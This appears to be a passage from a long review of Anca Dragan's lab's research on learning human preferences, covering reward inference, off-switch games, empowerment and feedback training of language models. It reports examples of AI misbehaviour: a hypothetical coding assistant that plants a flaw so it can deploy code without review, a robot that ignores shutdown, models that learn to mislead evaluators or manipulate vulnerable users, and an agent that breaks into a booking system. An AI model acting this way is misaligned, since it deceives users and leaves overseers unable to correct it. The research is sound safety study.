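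Rohin Shah, another of Dragan's students, studied how a robot could infer people's preferences from the state in which they leave a room. For example, a robot told to clean up might find a house of cards on the table. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), by Shah, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues, has the robot assume that someone has been acting in the room for some time and calculate how likely the room's present state would be under each candidate reward function. If a careless person would leave the cards standing 10% of the time and a careful one 90%, finding them standing raises the probability that the person cares about them from 0.5 to 0.9. The calculation requires the robot to know how the world works and roughly how long the person has been there. Shah and colleagues tested it in small simulated environments, where they could supply that knowledge.

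### When Dragan began to worry about objectives

Dragan has given two somewhat different accounts of how this interest began. In the 2024 talk, she showed an old video from Carnegie Mellon in which a robot followed her arm movements and tried to guess what she wanted it to pick up. She said this was how she started to ask "what the heck are human goals". Ten months earlier, she had said that objectives did not worry her in her early robotics work because robots "just didn't work". Everyone knew the robot should pick up the object without hitting anything, but it failed. In that account, she dated her concern to her time at Berkeley and the victory of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, over the champion Lee Sedol.

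In *What to optimize for*, the abstract for a July 2025 talk, Dragan says that her interest in this question began as an intuition in graduate school and became a central pursuit once she had her own lab. This is plausible, since a researcher can study how to infer a goal without worrying that a powerful machine will pursue the wrong one. Her early papers with Srinivasa are consistent with it. They had already proposed that a robot should learn each user's cost function, but that function described how someone liked to move an arm, and an error wasted a few seconds.

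AlphaGo probably did more to strengthen the concern than to start it. Dragan dated the match to 2015, but it took place in March 2016. In the same talk she said she began working on alignment in 2015, soon after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. She dated the work on comparisons to 2015 and 2016, and the assistance game paper appeared only three months after the match.

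Russell, a founder of inverse reinforcement learning, probably also influenced Dragan. In an older profile by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, Dragan said that the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig drew her into AI.

### Students with several teachers

Most of the younger researchers who worked with Dragan at Berkeley had other advisers too. Sadigh was already near the end of a doctorate under Sastry and Seshia when Dragan arrived, and later joined the Stanford faculty. Hadfield-Menell, who became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had Russell and Abbeel as advisers as well as Dragan. Russell also co-advised Shah. Jaime Fisac worked with Sastry and Claire Tomlin, a specialist in control theory, before moving to Princeton. Tomlin also co-advised Andrea Bajcsy, who joined the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where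 this line of research began. Andreea Bobu, now at MIT, comes closest to having studied under Dragan alone.

Bajcsy and Bobu stayed closest to the robot arms of Srinivasa's lab. When someone pushes a moving arm, a conventional controller treats the push as a disturbance and returns the arm to its planned path. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Dylan Losey and colleagues treated the push as evidence about the reward function, so a robot pushed away from a laptop continues to keep its distance. Bobu, with Bajcsy, Fisac and Dragan, then addressed the case where the reward function lacks a feature the person cares about. If no set of weights explains a push well, the person may care about something the robot cannot represent, so their method changes the robot's estimate only a little.

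Shah moved furthest from robotics. In June 2026 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced him as head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.) *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists his team's work on monitoring AI agents, studying models' internal workings, and using debate between AI systems to help human judges. The team's current work has little to do with learning a reward function from a person's movements.

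Some of that work does infer intent, but now the intent is an AI system's. The team investigates suspicious behaviour to find out whether a model meant harm. In one case, apparent self-preservation turned out to result from ambiguous instructions. The team has also proved that an observer can recover some of a capable agent's beliefs from its behaviour without assuming, as the lab's methods had, that the agent is close to rational.

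### Dragan's changing view of the risks

In a January 2017 interview with Conn (2017, *Anca Dragan Interview*), Dragan's main concern was that people specify objectives badly and machines then carry them out. She said robots would try to optimise whatever people told them to, rather than revolt. She also mentioned that a sufficiently intelligent robot might stop people from telling it to turn off, but admitted that this sounded far off.

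The Future of Life Institute's undated profile, *Anca Dragan*, probably comes from some years after the interview, since it lists her as an associate professor and the interview lists her as an assistant professor. In the profile, she was "highly skeptical" that progress at the time would lead to general AI soon, but she thought that even capable AI with a narrow purpose could have side effects that were catastrophic for society. Her concern about badly chosen objectives therefore did not depend on expecting general AI.

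By October 2024 Dragan was sorting the dangers of AI into four categories: misuse by people, systemic risks, accidents, and what she called optimised misalignment, in which an AI system competently pursues a goal that people do not want. She illustrated the last with a hypothetical programming assistant whose reviewers approve code that looks good but miss subtle faults. It therefore learns to get code deployed, whether or not the code does what people want. Later its developers let it run experiments with less supervision. The best way to achieve its goal is then to plant a weakness in the company's software that lets it deploy code without review.

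Dragan agreed with the common objection that a system clever enough to do this would also understand that nobody wants it, and said that her own worry had changed for this reason. Around 2015 she had feared that a robot would not know that the house of cards mattered, whereas Google's Gemini now gives the right answer when asked. But developers train the system towards a goal they have estimated from imperfect feedback, and do not know how to make its understanding of people part of that goal. She thought this combination encourages deception, because a system that knew people would object could succeed only by hiding its actions, whereas one that believed people wanted them would have no reason to hide them, so people could correct it.

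Developers might ask a model what people want and train it towards its answer. Dragan found this promising but not yet reliable. She described a model that was asked whether it would make people merely believe they were happy if real improvements were too costly. It refused when it had to explain its answer but agreed when it could reply only yes or no. This is one example from a 2024 model, so it is weak evidence about today's systems.

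Her argument depends more heavily on another premise, that AI systems will be able to pursue goals coherently in situations unlike their training. If they cannot, she said, "I think we're okay." She suggested several ways they might acquire this ability. For instance, a model that learns to predict what people write may learn to represent their goals and plan as they would. Later training would then only have to redirect that planning toward a different goal. Dragan presented these as possibilities that would be hard to rule out. She did not say that optimised misalignment was the most important of the four risks.

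Six months later, in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote that AGI could arrive "within the coming years", a clear change from the profile, which gave no date. The post introduced a longer Google DeepMind paper that used nearly the same four categories (it calls the systemic risks "structural") and concentrated on misuse and misalignment. Its proposals include using AI systems to help people judge other systems' answers, and monitors that reject an action or send it for review when its safety is uncertain. By July 2026, according to Shah and Farquhar, their team had helped build monitoring into Google's internal AI agents, the setting of Dragan's hypothetical programmer.

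In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, a Google platform for ideas about AGI, Dragan and Shah also argue for keeping AI reasoning readable. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can check these for signs of deception. The aim is similar to that of legible motion, which the lab produced by optimising the robot's movement for the observer. But optimising a chain of thought for its readers could teach a model to write reasoning that only looks acceptable, so developers have to be careful about training on it at all.

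## Whether AI systems should rely on models of what people want

All of Dragan's methods for learning reward functions need a human model, a rule that links what people do to what they want. Most use the noisily rational model, which Dragan described in 2023 as useful but "completely wrong", because people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. This mismatch between how a machine assumes people behave and how they actually behave is called human model misspecification. To address it, Dragan has worked on improving the model, keeping the machine unsure about the reward function, having it help people without inferring their goals, and drawing on what language models have already learned about people.

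### Better models of people

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Dragan simulated people with various irrational habits. They found that modeling them all as noisily rational harmed inference about what they wanted far more than the habits themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted walker heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to notice. A robot that models the walker as noisily rational infers that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

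No model of people will be perfect, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model can cause a very large error in what a robot infers people want. Suppose a heating dial has 1,000 settings, and a robot thinks its user is equally likely to want the room warm or cool. According to its model, people who want warmth choose setting 1,000 with probability 0.002, and people who want it cool do so with probability 0.0005. If the user chooses that setting, the robot calculates the probability that they want warmth as 0.002/0.0025, or 0.8. But suppose some people who want it cool turn the dial to the end because they think this switches the heating off, so the true probability for that group is 0.01. The model is wrong about less than 1% of their choices, yet the correct probability of warmth is 0.002/0.012,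 or 0.17. With a finer dial, an even smaller error in the model would distort the inference as much.

The proof uses the same trick on a continuous range of actions. It gives an imaginary person a bias towards exactly the actions in the robot's data and almost nowhere else. Hong and colleagues considered such a bias contrived and looked for a condition that would rule it out. They settled on log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, always curves downwards. Roughly, once an action has started to become less attractive as the parameter rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Under this condition,

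average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

Here c measures how sharply the curve bends. The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the situations the person encounters. If c is 4 and the model's error is 0.02, the average squared error in the reward is at most 0.01. Halving the model's error halves this upper bound, though the actual squared error in the reward may already be well below it.

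Log-concavity can fail even in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where moving up is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Dragan has said that the condition probably doesn't quite hold for human behaviour.

Their experiments were more encouraging. They simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the results of their actions or were still learning the task, and found that small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Ten people then played Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players. As they changed the robot's human model step by step from near-perfect play to this imitation, the robot got better at estimating where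 the players were trying to land. This was a favourable test because every step moved the model directly towards how the players actually behaved, whereas developers trying to improve a model of people don't know which changes will make it more accurate.

A small error in the reward can also make a machine behave very badly. Hong and colleagues set no upper limit on how badly, because in some unfamiliar environments, slight differences in reward lead to very different behaviour.

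Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, fixed a more specific fault in the noisily rational model, which counts near-identical options separately. If there are two equally good routes round an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, the model gives each a probability of 50%. If two more routes are added that barely differ from the one on the right, the probability of going left falls to 25%. The revised model divides each route's usual weight, exp(R), by a measure of how many similar routes there are, so the three on the right together count for about as much as one.

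In an online study with usable data from 77 participants, 47.5% of those who saw one good route on each side chose the left, compared with 41% of those who saw three on the right. For the second group, the noisily rational model had predicted 23% and the revised model 47.5%, and only the 23% prediction differed significantly from the result. Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a mug. When the robot learned from one demonstration and compared it with a small sample of other paths, the revised model usually gave more consistent results. When it pooled all 12 demonstrations, the noisily rational model was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, so the researchers could not tell which model was more accurate.

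Two papers relax other assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people whose behaviour changes as they learn, whereas most earlier work assumed fixed behaviour. This brings the research closer to Nikolaidis's studies of people who adapted to the robot. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a proof that if a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the objective, the learned reward works about as well in new settings as the demonstrator would. This requires the demonstrator's behaviour to fit some reward function close to the true one, and the habit of turning a dial to the end to switch it off may not fit one.

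These results make a good case for improving models of people, but they don't show that anyone can improve them enough. Dragan said in 2023 that she had spent a long time on the problem with little progress, and hoped that large AI models' understanding of people would help.

### Staying unsure about the reward

A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it. Suppose a robot thinks an action is worth either 2 or −3, with equal probability. If it acts, the average result is −0.5. If it lets a person who knows which value is right stop it, the −3 becomes 0 and the average rises to 1. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and others made this argument in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

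As with Dragan's emojis, this uncertainty guards against accidental correlations but not against systematically biased feedback. In an undated talk abstract, *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences*, Dragan similarly distinguishes between reward models that learn the wrong feature because it is easier to learn and those that misinterpret people's feedback.

Biased feedback is the harder problem because it supports a false conclusion. Suppose people want accurate answers but can't check the facts, and they choose a flattering answer over an accurate one in 60 of 100 comparisons. The machine is set to assume that people pick the kind of answer they want 73% of the time, as the noisily rational model predicts for a difference of one unit. Each choice of flattery then multiplies the odds that people want flattery by about 2.7, and each choice of accuracy divides them by the same amount.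 Because people chose flattery 20 more times than accuracy, the machine calculates odds of about 485 million to one that they want flattery. More feedback with the same bias would raise those odds further.

Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a wrong model can also remove the machine's reason to defer to people. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original assistance game.) In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54 and always chooses it. The robot is still unsure about θ, but learning θ would not change its decision.

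This fault causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since the best possible result is 2, the average is negative whatever the person does. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that it will do better by ignoring it. If engineers hard-code the robot to obey, the person can get an average of 0.9, unless the robot finds a way to avoid the situation in which the command works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down has a different problem, because a large enough reward makes correctly programmed robots shut down too. Carey therefore called for a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, in a machine with no incentive to disable it.

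Carey's robot doesn't account for the possibility that its own formula is wrong. A designer could try to include that possibility, but Carey answered that a machine can't feasibly reason about every mistake that might matter. This seems right, and it limits what uncertainty can achieve. A machine can be unsure only about things its designers allowed for, and people need a stop button most when the designers have overlooked something.

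*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) includes a proof that a robot can remain unsure of someone's goal even if that person always acts perfectly. For example, suppose an action is the only good way to reach goal A but one of two equally good ways to reach goal B. Seeing that action raises the probability of A from 0.5 to only 0.67. The paper's remedy is that the person chooses actions that inform the robot, and the robot interprets them accordingly.

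### Keeping people's options open

A machine that never infers a goal cannot infer the wrong one. It can instead try to increase a person's empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions can affect what happens. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues defined it in 2005:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present situation, A is a sequence of the person's actions and S′ is the resulting situation. I is the mutual information between A and S′, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If every action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of situations the person can reach. Someone who is boxed in can reach only one, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If a robot moves a box and the person can now reach eight places, their empowerment rises to 3 bits,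 and opening a second door to one of those places would not raise it further.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared the empowerment method with goal inference in a simulated grid, where a robot could move the four heavy blocks surrounding a person. When the robot chose between two possible goals and one was correct, goal inference always succeeded, and the person needed 2.57 steps on average. The success rate of goal inference fell to 50% when every square was a possible goal, and to 55% when the robot chose between two goals that were both wrong. In the failures, the robot put a block on the goal, and the person waited beside it, giving the robot no new information. The empowerment method succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8 steps.

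Du and colleagues then tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander with a software copilot. Empowerment was too slow to compute during play, so they used a rough substitute, the spread of positions the lander could reach. People landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training included this measure, compared with 17% when it did not. Their sense of control did not differ significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers gave the measure too much weight, the copilot stopped people from landing by keeping the lander hovering. Keeping options open can conflict with a person's goal, because reaching a goal often means giving up other options.

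Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. They reasoned that people have little influence over the future while they write predictable code, so an assistant should write that code and stop when the programmer has a decision to make. The method takes code that someone has written and trains the assistant on the longest next stretch to which a language model gives a total probability above a threshold. With a threshold of 1/16, the assistant would learn to continue for 26 tokens (pieces of text) if each had a probability of 90%, but only three if each had a probability of 50%.

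In a study of 18 programmers, 78% said they would enjoy using this assistant more than an untrained one whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens (p = .015). It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other. Participants accepted only 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other's, and later deleted less of the code they had accepted from it. These results support an assistant that interrupts less often and stops sooner, but they don't show that people had more control over the program.

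The abstract reports that the method raised a simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a trained baseline, but that figure matches only one of the six combinations of models, in which success rose from 9.7% to 28.2%. Against the same baseline, the gains in the other five ranged from 31% to 151%.

Both studies avoid choosing from a list of goals, but the coding assistant still relies on a model of people, because its language model has to predict what a programmer will write next. In the simulations, its instructions also included trying to infer what the person wanted. Ellis and colleagues have replaced a model of people's goals with a model of their behaviour, which is easier to check but can also be wrong. The assistant's training rule also estimates only an upper limit on empowerment.

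Helping one person can also take control away from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a simulated assistant, its user and a bystander in 400 small grids. They counted how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses control, empowerment | Bystander loses control, goal inference |
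|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows were not significant. In the last row, the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander might get in the user's way. Doing this offered less benefit under the empowerment method, which assumed that the bystander moved at random. This is the best direct evidence for empowerment over goal inference, although it comes from five-by-five grids without real people. When Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to increase the empowerment of both people, the bystander usually did at least as well, but the user reached fewer goals.

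*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) aims to correct other weaknesses in the usual definition of empowerment, which assumes that people can use all their options, ignores whether they achieve anything and gives no way to weigh several people's interests. The paper proposes a new objective, but only hypothesizes that an AI system could be both safe and useful without any knowledge of people's goals. Bhattacharjee's finding that users want different amounts of autonomy is another reason to doubt this, since a person may prefer a finished task to more choices.

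### Using what language models already know

Language models have learned about people and their mistakes from enormous amounts of text, so they may not need a formula for human choice. But as Dragan pointed out in 2024, developers train them on people's feedback, which can reward actions that the models can predict people would object to.

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to book a table at a full restaurant. The agent breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name, and the user sees the reservation and gives a thumbs up. A language model asked about this beforehand would probably answer that it was wrong. Developers could try to train the agent on that judgement, but the model in Dragan's example changed its answer when it could reply only yes or no. Developers would have to decide which wording revealed what the model knew, and training towards one answer could produce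 the opposite behaviour from training towards the other.

Training on feedback can lead models away from what people want. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained language models on tasks with known correct answers. When they used a reward learned from human judgements, the models learned to persuade evaluators even when wrong. When they rewarded only correct answers or working code, correctness improved, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were often unconvincing, and people tended to say they were unsure. Developers who rely on people's approval can therefore reward wrong answers and overlook better ones.

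Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else, so checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. Both studies used models that are now old, and the second did not involve real users. They show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often current systems behave this way.

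A more recent theoretical paper, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), explains why more intense training can make matters worse. It treats the learned reward as a mixture:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is an irrelevant feature that people rate highly, and α is the share of the reward r that reflects q. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), so a smaller λ means more intense training. Suppose that before training, a model gives an honest answer (q = 1, s = 0) or a misleading one (q = 0, s = 1) equally often, and α is 0.4. Training then raises the probability of the misleading answer to 55% if λ = 1 and to 88% if λ = 0.1.

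The same formula applies if the reward comes from a language model's judgement of what people want. That judgement might be right more often than human feedback, but if it favours an irrelevant feature strongly enough, training will produce a system that exploits this. Dragan's suggestion is therefore promising only if the model's knowledge remains accurate when another system is trained to score well on it, which is much harder than giving sensible answers to ordinary questions.

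### Experiments that could separate the four approaches

Most of these studies test one approach at a time, or compare two in simulation. A better comparison would use real people and a task where researchers know the true goal, perhaps because they privately assigned one to each participant. Researchers could then hide some of the machine's mistakes from participants, which would bias their feedback by a known amount. A machine that accurately models this bias should still find the true goal, while one that starts out unsure of the goal but doesn't model the bias should become confident in the wrong goal. It would also be important to test whether better models of people work for new people and new tasks.

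Researchers could test uncertainty separately by introducing something that never appeared in training, and then putting a sign error like Carey's into the reward function. The uncertain machine should ask for help in the first case. If it also obeyed a stop command in the second, Carey's objection would matter less in practice than in theory.

Empowerment should do better as the number of possible goals grows, if the results from the simulated grids hold for people. An experiment could increase the number of goals from two to several hundred to find where empowerment overtakes goal inference. The experiment should include goals that require giving up options, such as landing a spacecraft, and a bystander with goals of their own.

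For language models, researchers could prompt a model in several wordings for what each participant wanted, then train another system using the answers as the reward. If the scores rose and participants achieved more of their assigned goals, developers could rely much less on human ratings. If the scores rose but participants achieved fewer of those goals, the model's answers would be good enough for advice but not yet for use as a training target.
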